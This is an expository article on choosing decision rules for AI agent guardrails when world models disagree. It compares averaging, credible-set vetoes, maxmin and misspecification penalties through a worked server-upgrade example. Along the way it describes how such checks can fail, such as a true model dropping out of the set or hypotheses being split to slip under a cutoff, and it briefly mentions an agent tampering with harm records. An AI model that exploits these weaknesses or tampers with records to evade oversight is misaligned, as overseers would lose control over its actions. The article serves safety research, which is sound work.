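# Choosing a decision rule for an AI guardrail when credible world models disagree

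## The decision a guardrail faces when its models disagree

In AI safety, a guardrail is a check that decides whether to allow an AI agent's proposed action, block it or send it for review. The agent is usually a program built around a large language model, and it runs commands, edits files or fills in web forms on somebody's behalf. Simple guardrails already ship with commercial products. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes coding assistants, such as Claude Code and Copilot CLI, whose users write rules for what the tool may do, may not do and must ask about first. Another review, *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), lists sensitive data, irreversible operations and confidence below a set level as common triggers for pausing an agent for human review.

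Rules like these apply to the action itself, whereas a predictive guardrail evaluates the action's likely consequences. To do this it needs a world model, meaning a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to the consequences of each action, including harm. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents such a guardrail for agents that operate a computer. In one of its examples, an agent has to get a Python project running, so it changes the system-wide Python version. The code now runs and the change looks harmless, but the package manager and some critical services depended on the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling the system. In SafePred, a language model serves as the world model. It describes an action's immediate result and its longer-run effect on the task, compares both with a list of safety policies, and reports any violations, which a fixed formula turns into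 a risk score.

These forecasts are not yet very good. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models as predictors in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They found that a model can have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the risky cases, because most actions are harmless and a forecast of "harmless" is usually right. Several models got markedly worse at spotting risk beyond the first step. The researchers also let the forecasts veto actions. On digital workflows, this raised the safety scores of all four agents they tried by roughly 3 to 10 points out of 100. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose for one agent and fell for the other three.

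Given that record, a designer has good reason not to rely on only one world model. But a guardrail that uses several needs a rule for what to do when they disagree.

### Risk and ambiguity

More evidence does not always settle the disagreement. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that several competing explanations typically fit any set of observations. Two explanations that agree about everything seen so far can still predict different outcomes for an action that no one has tried.

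Decision theorists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, as with a fair die or a disk drive with a long failure record, from ambiguity, where it is uncertain which probabilities are right. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the difference in 1961 with a choice between two urns, described in Heal and Millner's *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics* (2017). The first urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The second holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an undisclosed proportion. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, so if they assign probabilities at all, they must assign one half to red in both. Yet many of them would rather bet on red from the first urn than from the second, for the same prize. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion, and no single set of probabilities is consistent with it.

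An action with a well-measured 2% chance of harm is like a draw from the first urn. An action to which one credible model gives a 0.1% chance of harm and another gives 20% is like a draw from the second. The question is whether a guardrail should treat the two actions alike if the weighted average of the two models' estimates is also 2%.

### One action against a limit, or several against each other

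There are two ways to pose the guardrail's task, and people often run them together.

In a threshold test, the guardrail estimates the probability that a single proposed action will cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a limit C. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this test, treating harm as a yes-or-no event to which each world model assigns a probability. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping group, uses a relative test in which the guardrail withholds an output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with withholding it. People have to specify what counts as harm, which the later paper treats as a hard normative question that the mathematics does not answer.

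The other form is choice from a menu, where the guardrail compares a set of actions and picks one. Each action gets a value under each world model, counting both benefits and harm. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe the standard procedure for such choices. The guardrail first eliminates any dominated action, meaning one for which some alternative is at least as good under every model and better under at least one. Nearly everyone accepts this step. The guardrail then chooses among the remaining actions, and Dominitz and Manski hold that there are reasonable ways to do this but no single best one.

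SafePred combines the two forms. It keeps the candidate actions whose risk score is at or below a threshold, lets the agent choose among them, and requests new candidates if none remain.

A threshold test needs no estimate of what the task is worth, which is convenient but means it cannot distinguish a vital repair from a cosmetic one. A menu requires someone to value harm in the same units as the task. Many people would rather not write that number down, but whoever sets C has usually committed to one anyway, as an example shows.

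### Three models, three actions

Suppose an agent proposes to change the Python version on a shared server, and three world models fit what the guardrail has observed. Nothing important depends on the old version in M1, a few scripts do in M2, and critical services do in M3. Their posterior weights, the probabilities that the models are right given the evidence, are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The chance that the change causes serious harm is 0.001 under M1, 0.01 under M2 and 0.2 under M3.

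The figures and values are invented. A completed task is worth 10 and harm is worth −1,000. Sending the action to a human reviewer subtracts 4 and cuts the probability of harm to a twentieth. Blocking is worth 0, assuming that leaving the server alone hurts nobody (a real default action can carry its own risks). If p is the probability of harm without review, allowing is worth 10 − 1,000p and review is worth 10 − 4 − 50p.

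| | M1 (weight 0.6) | M2 (weight 0.3) | M3 (weight 0.1) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm probability if allowed | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0236 |
| Value of allowing | 9 | 0 | −190 | −13.6 |
| Value of review | 5.95 | 5.5 | −4 | 4.82 |
| Value of blocking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No action is dominated, because allowing is best if M1 is right, review is best if M2 is right and blocking is best if M3 is right. The first step of the standard procedure therefore eliminates no actions, and the choice depends entirely on the second step.

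Review carries a charge of 4 because human attention is finite and a guardrail uses some of it whenever it escalates, as Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that frequent or hurried approval requests can make the reviews themselves worse. A flat charge is therefore a simplification, since on a busy system both the 4 and the "twentieth" would worsen as requests pile up.

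### Averaging, the standard answer

The usual way to handle several models is to weight each model's prediction by its posterior probability and act on the average. The average is 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−190) = −13.6 for allowing the action, 3.57 + 1.65 − 0.4 = 4.82 for sending it for review, and 0 for blocking it. A guardrail that follows this rule sends the action for review.

Averaging is not reckless, because a model with little weight can still raise the mean substantially if it predicts a high probability of harm. M3 has a tenth of the weight but contributes 0.02 of the mean harm probability of 0.0236, or about 85%.

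In threshold form, averaging compares the 0.0236 with a limit C. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call this the posterior predictive guardrail and use it as one of their points of comparison. With C at 0.05, the change to the server passes, although its average value is −13.6. With C at 0.01 it fails, and if failing means blocking, the guardrail gives up the 4.82 that review would have brought. If allowing and blocking are the only options, allowing is worth more exactly when p is below 0.01, so a limit of 0.01 gives the same decision as comparing their average values. If review is also an option, allowing is best only when p is below about 0.0042. A threshold chosen without considering the alternatives will generally be wrong, at least by the standard of average value.

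Averaging is the default for two reasons. The first is arithmetic, since no other rule does better on average if the weights are right. The deeper reason is a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954. As Heal and Millner explain it, anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms must behave as if they assigned a single probability to each event and maximised expected utility. The crucial axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two bets give the same prize when a certain horse loses, that prize should not affect the choice between them. Someone who would rather win a trip to Paris than a trip to London should have that preference whether the consolation prize is Rome or Los Angeles. The principle is hard to object to, but someone who replaces averaging with an ambiguity-averse rule usually has to violate it in some cases.

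Howard Raiffa made a similar point in reply to Ellsberg. A person facing the second urn can choose the colour by flipping a fair coin, which makes the chance of winning exactly one half whatever the urn contains. Raiffa argued that there was therefore never a reason to prefer the first urn. Heal and Millner accept the argument for urns but deny that it applies to most real decisions. The coin works because red and black are interchangeable, and that symmetry suggests a natural prior, or set of starting weights. M1 and M3 have no such symmetry. A coin flip between allowing and blocking the change to the server would still leave a harm probability of either 0.0005 or 0.1, depending on which model is right.

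### Where the weights come from

The main argument against averaging is that the weights shouldn't be trusted. By Bayes' rule, a model's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it assigned to the observed data. If M1, M2 and M3 fit the data equally well, that probability cancels, and the weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are just the prior weights.

The basis for the prior therefore matters. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* favours theories that are simpler in some meaningful sense, such as having a shorter description. Dominitz and Manski reject this because they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They also say there is commonly little credible basis for choosing a prior at all. If they are right, M3 might have a weight of 0.1 only because a server with hidden dependencies takes longer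 to describe than one without them, which seems a poor reason to discount it.

In principle, the guardrail could quickly collect evidence that separates the models. If each attempt is independent, ten harmless changes on similar servers would cut M3's weight from 10% to about 1%. But if M3 is right, ten attempts have an 89% chance of causing harm at least once, and the guardrail exists to prevent such experiments.

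Adding more models does not necessarily help either. Heal and Millner illustrate this with twenty published probability distributions for how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. The models behind them share data and physical equations, so they are not independent, and naively pooling the distributions is a bad idea. World models drawn from one language model would presumably share its blind spots in the same way.

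How much any of this changes the decision depends on which actions are available. If review is available and M1 and M2 keep their two-to-one ratio, averaging favors review for any weight on M3 between about 0.1% and 59%. Without review, the best action switches from allowing the change to blocking it at about 3%, so a designer who gives M3 a weight of 2% allows the change and one who gives it 5% blocks it. It is hard to see what evidence could favor one of those weights over the other. Itzhak Gilboa and his co-authors, whom Heal and Millner quote, say that picking one number in such a position is "akin to pretending that we know something that we don't."

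The alternatives come from the literature on beliefs that no single prior can express, surveyed in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011). Each starts from a credible set, the world models that the guardrail considers plausible. Maxmin chooses the action with the highest expected value under its worst credible model. Alpha-maxmin scores each action by a weighted average of its worst-model and best-model values, with weight alpha on the worst. Smooth ambiguity keeps the weights on the models but applies a concave function to each model's expected value before averaging, so that models with low expected values count for more. Minimax regret compares each action with the best available action under each credible model, then chooses the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.

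## Deciding which models count and what blocking means

Before applying any of these four rules, somebody has to decide which models belong in the credible set and what happens when the guardrail blocks an action. Much of the outcome depends on these two choices. Averaging is not very sensitive to the first, because a model with very little weight rarely moves the mean much. A rule based on the worst credible model is far more sensitive, and adding or dropping a single model can reverse its result. The second choice matters because the proposed action is compared with what happens if it is blocked.

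### Cutting the list by posterior weight

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. If the committee instead acts on the highest of its members' harm estimates, it cannot underestimate the danger, because the right estimate is among them. But a large committee will nearly always include someone who expects a catastrophe, so it needs a test for who can be a member.

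Their test ranks the theories by posterior weight and works down the list, keeping a running total of the weights that includes the current theory's. A theory enters the credible set if its weight is at least a fraction kappa of that total. The guardrail then takes the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set assigns to the action, and rejects the action if that probability exceeds the limit C.

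In the server example, M1 accounts for all of the running total when it is added, M2 for 0.3 out of 0.9, and M3 for 0.1 out of 1.

| Set cutoff (kappa) | Models admitted | Highest harm probability | Verdict with C = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | M1 | 0.001 | allow |
| 0.2 | M1, M2 | 0.01 | allow |
| 0.05 | M1, M2, M3 | 0.2 | reject |

The verdict changes between the last two rows even though the evidence and the rule stay the same. In the middle row, a "worst-case" guardrail with kappa at 0.2 allows the change, while an averaging guardrail with C at 0.02 rejects it because the averaged harm probability was 0.0236. Using the worst model on a short list can therefore be less cautious than averaging over a long one.

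The set also depends on how finely someone divides the hypotheses. Suppose an engineer replaces M3 with ten versions, one for each critical service that might break, and gives each a weight of 0.01. The first version now holds about 1% of the running total and the rest hold less, so with kappa at 0.05 all ten drop out. The highest credible harm probability falls from 0.2 to 0.01 without any new evidence about the server, while the average stays the same.

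### What the guarantee covers

Bengio and colleagues cut the list this way because it lets them prove a bound. Let P be the prior weight of the true theory, and let delta be the chance of failure the designer will tolerate. If kappa is below delta times P, then with probability at least 1 − delta the true theory is in the credible set at every step. When it is, the highest harm probability in the set is at least as high as the true one for every action. The bound does not require observations to be independent, which matters because an agent's behaviour changes what it observes.

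The proof uses 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true theory. On average, this quantity never rises from one observation to the next. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. Someone who buys the share and waits for its price to rise twentyfold can succeed at most one time in twenty, because otherwise the strategy would make money on average. So the true theory's weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior weight. Any theory whose weight is at least kappa gets into the set, because the running total never exceeds 1.

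In the server example, suppose the prior weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and M3 is right. With kappa at 0.05, delta has to be above 0.5, so the guarantee gives slightly less than 50% assurance. If four changes on similar servers turn out harmless, which has a 41% chance under M3, M3's weight drops to about 4.4% and it leaves the set. From then on, the guardrail's highest estimate is 0.01 for an action whose true risk is 0.2. To get 95% assurance, the designer needs kappa below 0.005. M3 then stays in the set until the fifteenth harmless change in a row, and a run that long has a probability of only 3.5% if M3 is right.

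Nobody knows the prior weight of the true theory, since nobody knows which theory is true. If the prior halves with each extra bit of description, a theory that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million, and 95% assurance requires a kappa below about 5 in 100 million. A cutoff that low admits a great many theories that predict harm. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, because some simple theories will fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help. They also expect the set of admitted theories to be much harder to compute than the posterior.

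Some versions of the bound need no cutoff, but they have serious drawbacks. One multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its harm probability, takes the largest product and divides it by delta times P. For the server, with M3 true and delta at 0.05, that gives 0.02 / 0.005 = 4, which is useless as a ceiling because probabilities never exceed 1. Another version assumes independent observations and uses the harm probability of the theory with the largest product as the ceiling, here M3's 0.2. That ceiling holds once there is enough data, but the theorem does not specify how much is enough.

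One of their examples shows why a guardrail should consider more than the single best-fitting theory. One theory takes "harm" to mean that harm has occurred, while a rival takes it to mean that harm has been recorded. As long as the recording system works, both fit equally well, however much data there is. If the system fails, the data will start to favour the second theory, which is wrong. A small enough kappa very probably keeps both theories in the set until then, and if the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with them.

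### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tried the cutoff in a small simulated bandit problem, a game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten arms and receives a random reward. At the start of each episode, the program draws ten yes-or-no features for every arm, which the agent can see, and a hidden string of ten zeros and ones that determines which features count towards the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that count, and individual rewards vary around it with a variance of 1. A theory is a guess at the hidden string. The agent starts with equal weight on each of the 1,024 theories and updates the weights after every reward. It chooses partly at random, favouring arms with high expected reward.

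A reward above a certain threshold makes the bandit explode, which counts as a death and ends the episode. The threshold is roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, so an agent seeking reward tends to choose the arms most likely to kill it. The researchers meant this to mimic cases where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. Without an explosion, an episode lasts 25 steps, or fewer if the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

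They averaged deaths and reward over 10,000 episodes for several values of the limit C. They tested the credible-set guardrail, an averaging guardrail, the version that assumes independent data (the data in this game are not independent), and a "cheating" guardrail that is given the true theory.

| Guardrail | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| Cheating | almost no deaths when C is small enough, many at C = 0.1 |
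| Averaging | no deaths at small C, frequent deaths at larger C, generally less reward than cheating |
| Credible set, kappa near 1 | rejects few arms and dies often; reward rises at first, but at C = 0.1 early deaths begin to reduce it |
| Credible set, middling kappa | close to averaging, sometimes better on both counts and sometimes worse on both |
| Credible set, kappa near 0 | rejects almost every arm even at larger C, with few deaths and little reward |
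| Independent-data version | about as conservative as the credible set with a low kappa |

Even perfect knowledge did not prevent deaths at C = 0.1, because a risk that is tolerable once adds up over 25 steps.

The researchers also checked how often the bound held. They let an agent pick arms uniformly at random for another 10,000 episodes, with no rejections and no deaths, and compared the highest harm probability in the set with the true one. The theorem guarantees that the highest probability in the set is at least as high as the true one with a frequency of at least 1 − kappa/P. With 1,024 equally likely theories, this guarantees nothing unless kappa is below about 0.001. At larger cutoffs, the bound held far more often than guaranteed because it held on the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered least. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large kappa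 usually gave an estimate that was too low.

The setting was about as favorable to the method as it could be, since the true theory was always on the list, its prior weight was known, and the list was short enough to go through in full. Even so, no cutoff reliably beat averaging on both deaths and reward. A 95% guarantee here requires a kappa below 0.00005, where the guardrail rejects nearly everything.

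### A cut that ignores the prior

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) build the set without a prior in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*. They use relative likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under a model divided by its probability under the best-fitting model. They keep every model whose relative likelihood is at least a chosen threshold. A threshold of 1 keeps only the best-fitting model, and lowering it towards 0 adds models until the set contains them all.

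M1, M2 and M3 fit the server data equally well, so each has a ratio of 1 and all three stay in the set at any level. The posterior cutoff of 0.2 had dropped M3 only because of its prior. Keeping M3 is an improvement for anyone who shares Dominitz and Manski's distrust of priors.

But every other hypothesis that matches the record so far also gets a ratio of 1, including one under which the next command wipes the disk. If the prior doesn't exclude such hypotheses, whoever writes the list of candidates has to. I would not call that prior-free in any deep sense, because the judgement is still made, but at an earlier step where it is harder to see.

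Löhr and colleagues interpret the set as a confidence region, based on Wilks' theorem. For a smooth family of models with one adjustable number and plenty of independent data, keeping every model with a ratio above about 0.15 retains the true one 95% of the time. A list of three separate models does not meet those conditions. Nine harmless changes in a row lower M3's ratio to 0.135, which removes it from the set. If M3 is right, that run has a 13% chance of happening, which is well above the 5% error rate the theorem would give. Wilks' theorem also applies only to a single check of the data, whereas the bound of Bengio and colleagues holds however often the guardrail checks.

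Searching through every possible neural network for plausible ones is infeasible, so Löhr and colleagues instead estimate which probabilities are plausible for the case at hand. They weight each training example by how closely it resembles that case in the network's internal representation. The set of plausible probabilities widens as similar examples become scarcer. Suppose the level is 0.05 and none of the similar cases on record ended in harm. With n such cases, the highest plausible harm probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 26% for 10 cases, 3% for 100 and 0.3% for 1,000. A guardrail with C at 0.05 would reject the action until it had 59 such cases.

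A guardrail could use that behaviour, since its models are least reliable on unfamiliar actions. Löhr and colleagues tested their method on images of blood cells that they corrupted more and more severely. As accuracy fell, their sets widened substantially, while those of the competing methods barely grew. The method's weak point is its measure of resemblance, because a server with hidden dependencies may look just like one without them, and then the precedents come from the wrong kind of server. The researchers say the method's sensitivity to the representation needs closer study, and they leave open whether the sets can come with formal guarantees.

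### When every model on the list is wrong

The guarantees so far assume that the true model is on the list. The online chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* adds misspecification, where the models give flawed probabilities in unknown ways, as a third kind of uncertainty alongside risk and ambiguity.

If the true theory has a prior weight of zero, no positive kappa is below delta times P, so the bound does not apply. The posterior can also fail to converge. Bengio and colleagues describe a case with two models that err in opposite directions. Suppose one model puts the probability of harm at 0.3, the other puts it at 0.7, and the true value is 0.5. Starting from equal weights, each harmless outcome multiplies the odds on the 0.3 model by 7/3, and each harmful outcome divides them by the same factor. Once harmless outcomes lead by four, the 0.3 model has about 97% of the weight. With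 kappa at 0.05, the other model drops out, and the "highest credible" harm probability is 0.3, well below the true value. Because harmful and harmless outcomes are equally likely, a lead of four in either direction takes only 16 observations on average. More data does not help, because the weights keep swinging between near-certainty in one wrong model and near-certainty in the other.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues still require a correct model among the candidates. They defend this requirement by including as candidates anything that natural language, mathematics or computer code of unlimited length can express. That defence is reasonable for an idealised predictor, but it gives little reason to expect a correct model among a guardrail's three models of a server.

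*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) offers a remedy that does not require the true model to be on the list. It calls the listed models "structured" because there is a substantive reason for including each one. Around them it places a "protective belt" of unstructured models, which are all the other probability distributions. The method scores an action by taking its expected value under every distribution, adding a penalty that grows with the distribution's distance from the nearest listed model, and choosing the lowest total. The penalty raises the totals for distant distributions, so they seldom determine the score.

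In the most convenient version, the distance is relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, multiplied by a number lambda. A small lambda means a strong fear of misspecification. Nobody then has to search through the unstructured models, because the score reduces to a formula that uses only the listed ones:

score = the minimum over listed models q of −lambda × ln E_q[exp(−u / lambda)]

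Here u is the value of the outcome and E_q is the average under model q. As lambda grows without limit, the formula approaches maxmin. On this account, maxmin suits someone who is unsure which listed model is right but trusts that one of them is.

A guardrail with only M1 on its list allows the change, because allowing it is worth 9 and review is worth 5.95. Adding the belt with lambda at 300 in effect multiplies M1's odds of harm by exp(1,000/300), or about 28, which raises the harm probability from 0.1% to 2.7%. The expected value of allowing the change drops to −17.3, and the penalty adds back 19.3, for a score of 2.0. Review scores 5.6, so the guardrail now sends the change to a person, much as it would with M2 on the list. With lambda at 1,000, allowing scores 8.3 and review scores 5.9, so the guardrail still allows the change.

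The belt leaves out any outcome that every listed model rules out, such as the change corrupting the backups. Multiplying a probability of zero by 28 still gives zero, so this version of the criterion ignores that outcome however small lambda is. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that dropping one of their axioms removes the restriction, but the criterion then treats outcomes that every listed model excludes as possible. A designer can get some of the same protection by requiring every world model to give serious harms a probability above zero. Lambda, like kappa, is a matter of judgement. It has the same units as the values of the actions, so a lambda that suits one guardrail may make another far too cautious or too permissive.

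### What the guardrail falls back on

Blocking an action also has consequences. In the server example, blocking had a value of 0 because we assumed that the old Python version harms nobody. Suppose instead that the old version has a security hole with an expected loss of 20, while the models of the upgrade stay the same. Blocking, the default action, now has a value of −20. If review is not available, the averaging rule now leads to allowing the change, which has an average value of −13.6.

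The log-odds test in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues counts only the risk of harm that releasing a prediction adds to the default of withholding it. The guardrail converts the probabilities of harm with and without the release to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and subtracts the second from the first. It treats a negative difference as zero and withholds the prediction if the difference reaches a set trigger.

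Both probabilities come from a single predictor trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior. The 2024 guardrail took the maximum over a set of theories, whereas this one in effect uses their average, so M3 would have a weight of one tenth and the estimate for the server would be 0.0236. For caution, Bengio and colleagues rely instead on a threshold low enough to allow for estimation error and a posterior that retains several interpretations of "harm". They state the resulting safety claim relative to the posterior, whereas the 2024 bound, though demanding, applied to the true probability. They treat whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards as a separate question.

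Measuring the rise in log-odds has some odd effects. The table uses a trigger of 0.69, which corresponds to a doubling of the odds.

| Harm probability if withheld | Harm probability if released | Rise in log-odds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 2.30 | withhold |
| 0.001 | 0.0236 | 3.18 | withhold |
| 0.02 | 0.0236 | 0.17 | release |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.54 | release |

The guardrail withholds a prediction that adds nine chances in a million and releases one that adds ten in a hundred. This may be tolerable for catastrophes that are extremely unlikely without the AI system, where any large proportional increase is suspicious. For everyday harms with a high background rate, it seems backwards. If abstaining carries no risk, its log-odds of harm are minus infinity and every action fails. Bengio and colleagues avoid infinities by keeping probabilities a small distance away from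 0 and 1, but that distance then affects whether an action passes. The server change raises the log-odds by 5.5 with a floor of one in ten thousand and by 10.1 with a floor of one in a million.

The test also assumes that abstaining is the conservative choice and that no action follows it. Bengio and colleagues state this explicitly. They say that where abstaining carries its own risk, the threshold needs separate analysis, and a guardrail for an agent needs a conservative default action or policy to fall back on. A similar assumption was implicit in the exploding bandit, where the episode ended without harm if the guardrail rejected every arm.

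Agents often work in places where stopping is not safe. Suppose an agent is halfway through moving a database when the guardrail examines its next step. Continuing has a 20% chance of losing data. Stopping has a 30% chance, because half of the records are in each place. Continuing is less risky than stopping, so it passes the test at any trigger. But suppose the agent could also restore the old database, with a 1% chance of loss. Measured against that default, continuing raises the log-odds by 3.2 and fails. The result therefore depends on the choice of default, and whoever chose "stop" may not have considered half-finished jobs.

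The default, like the other actions, therefore needs a value under each world model. Those values may differ too, because the models that differ over what depends on the old Python version could also differ over how soon somebody will attack it.

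## Judging an action by its worst model, or by its worst and best

With a list of credible models and a value for every action under each of them, a guardrail can compare its options without using the posterior weights at all. Maxmin does this by scoring each action on its lowest value:

score of action a = the minimum over credible models m of E_m[u(a)]

Here E_m[u(a)] is the expected value of action a under model m. In the server example, allowing the change scores −190, review scores −4 and blocking scores 0, so the guardrail blocks the change. Under averaging, it sent the change to a reviewer.

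That verdict depends as much on the default as on M3. When the security hole makes blocking worth −20, the guardrail chooses review, so maxmin does not inherently favour inaction. The worst model can also differ between actions. If the models disagreed about the security hole, the score for blocking could come from M1 and the score for review from M3.

The idea comes from statistics, where Abraham Wald recommended in 1950 minimising the largest expected loss, which is maxmin with the signs reversed. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), the working paper behind their 1989 article, quotes his view that this is generally "a reasonable solution of the decision problem" when the experimenter has no prior. It also distinguishes the rule from minimax regret, which Savage suggested.

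Ignoring the weights is equivalent to considering every possible set of weights. A weighted average can't fall below the smallest value being averaged, so an action's lowest value over M1, M2 and M3 is also its lowest average over all possible weightings. This suits a designer who thinks the weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have no basis, but it is drastic because it treats them as no more credible than weights of 0, 0 and 1.

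In threshold form, maxmin becomes a veto rule that blocks an action if the harm probability under any credible model exceeds a single limit. The 2024 guardrail of Bengio and colleagues works this way. When review is also an option, maxmin has two limits. It allows an action if the highest harm probability under any credible model is below about 0.0042, sends it to review if that probability is between 0.0042 and 0.12, and blocks it above 0.12.

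Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, connect the rule to the precautionary principle, which they read as judging a policy by the opinion of the most pessimistic expert. They make the connection through a condition called default to certainty, which favours the certain option when the experts are not unanimous. Blocking the server change is certain in this sense, because it is worth 0 under all three models. The condition doesn't help with the half-finished database move, because stopping it is not a certain option.

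### What the axioms ask for

Gilboa and Schmeidler start from a person's ranking of acts, where an act determines what happens in each possible state of the world. Most of their axioms are standard. They require the ranking to cover every pair of acts, be transitive and have no sudden jumps. They also require that an act at least as good as another in every state ranks at least as high, and that the person isn't indifferent among all acts. The other two axioms, uncertainty aversion and certainty independence, are distinctive to the rule.

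Uncertainty aversion requires that if a person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Suppose an agent can route an update through an eastern data centre or a western one. The eastern route is worth 10 if model J is right and −10 if model K is right, and the western route is the reverse. Maxmin scores each route at −10. A coin flip between them has an expected value of 0 under both models, so a maxmin guardrail strictly prefers to hedge by flipping the coin. An averaging guardrail with equal weights is indifferent between the two routes and the coin flip.

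Under the usual independence axiom, mixing two acts with the same third act, in the same proportions, never reverses a preference between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken this to certainty independence, which applies only when the third act has the same result in every state. The reason is again hedging, as a choice between two kinds of backup illustrates.

| Option | Value under J | Value under K | Maxmin score |
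|---|---|---|---|
| Network backup | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Local backup | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coin flip: network backup or an option worth 0 under J and 6 under K | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Coin flip: local backup or that same option | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Coin flip: network backup or a sure 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Coin flip: local backup or a sure 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without mixing, the local backup ranks above the network backup. Mixing both with the option that does well under K reverses the order, because that option does well where the network backup does badly but doesn't hedge the local backup. Mixing both with a sure 6 hedges neither, so the local backup still ranks higher. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that people find it easier to picture a mixture with a constant act, so they are less likely to change their minds about it.

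They proved that a person's ranking obeys the axioms if and only if the person behaves as if maximising the minimum expected utility over some set of probability distributions. The ranking determines this set uniquely, and the utilities up to a choice of scale.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person with such preferences acts as if using some set of models, and they derive this set from the person's choices. This matters to a guardrail designer because they do not prove that the set should contain every model that fits the data, and the axioms do not require it to include M3.

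### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

An agent that judges every action by its worst model may never try anything new, and so may never learn that the model is wrong. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealised reinforcement learner (a program that chooses actions to collect reward) meant to avoid this problem. It ranks its world models by posterior weight and selects them in order, starting with the highest, until their combined weight exceeds a share beta of the total. Then it follows the plan whose expected reward is highest under the worst of the selected models.

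In the server example, this rule gives a different decision in each range of beta. Below 0.6, the set contains only M1, and the guardrail allows the change. From 0.6 up to 0.9, the set contains M1 and M2. The worst value across the two is 0 for allowing and 5.5 for review, so the guardrail chooses review. From 0.9 upward, the set also includes M3, and the guardrail blocks the change. Splitting a hypothesis into several versions is also less likely to remove it from the set under a combined share than under the cutoff kappa. If ten versions of M3 hold 0.01 each and beta is 0.95, six of them still enter the set.

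The agent can also defer to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, it randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates how much reward the mentor would collect in that world. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. For example, if the mentor's reward is 0.7, the agent's worst-case value is 0.3, and the margin is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the agent defers with a probability of 20%. It always defers when every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible value.

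Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually performs at least as well as the mentor's and the chance that the agent asks for help approaches zero.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let E be any such event, such as the deletion of the backups. The agent's models include a twin of the true model that matches it exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no data can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their weights never changes. While the twin is in the set, any plan that brings about E immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else, or defers if nothing else scores above zero. This holds even if nobody has defined E or thought of it beforehand.

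The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least 1 − (1 − beta)/w, where w is the twin's prior weight. The proof uses the same share-price argument as the bound in the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues, and the required thresholds are similarly strict. If w is one in a million, 95% assurance requires a beta of at least 0.99999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long run of mentor-led actions and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If that raises the true model's weight to one half and the twin has a thousandth of that weight, a beta of 0.999975 is enough.

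The results need several assumptions. The true world must be among the agent's models, and the mentor's policy must be among its models of the mentor. Rewards that the agent actually observes must stay above some positive minimum. The safety theorem also requires the agent's list of world models to include every model within some limit on computing time and memory, and recognising E must be feasible within a related limit. Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm for a powerful agent. Their performance results hold only asymptotically, with no bound on how much help the agent asks for along the way.

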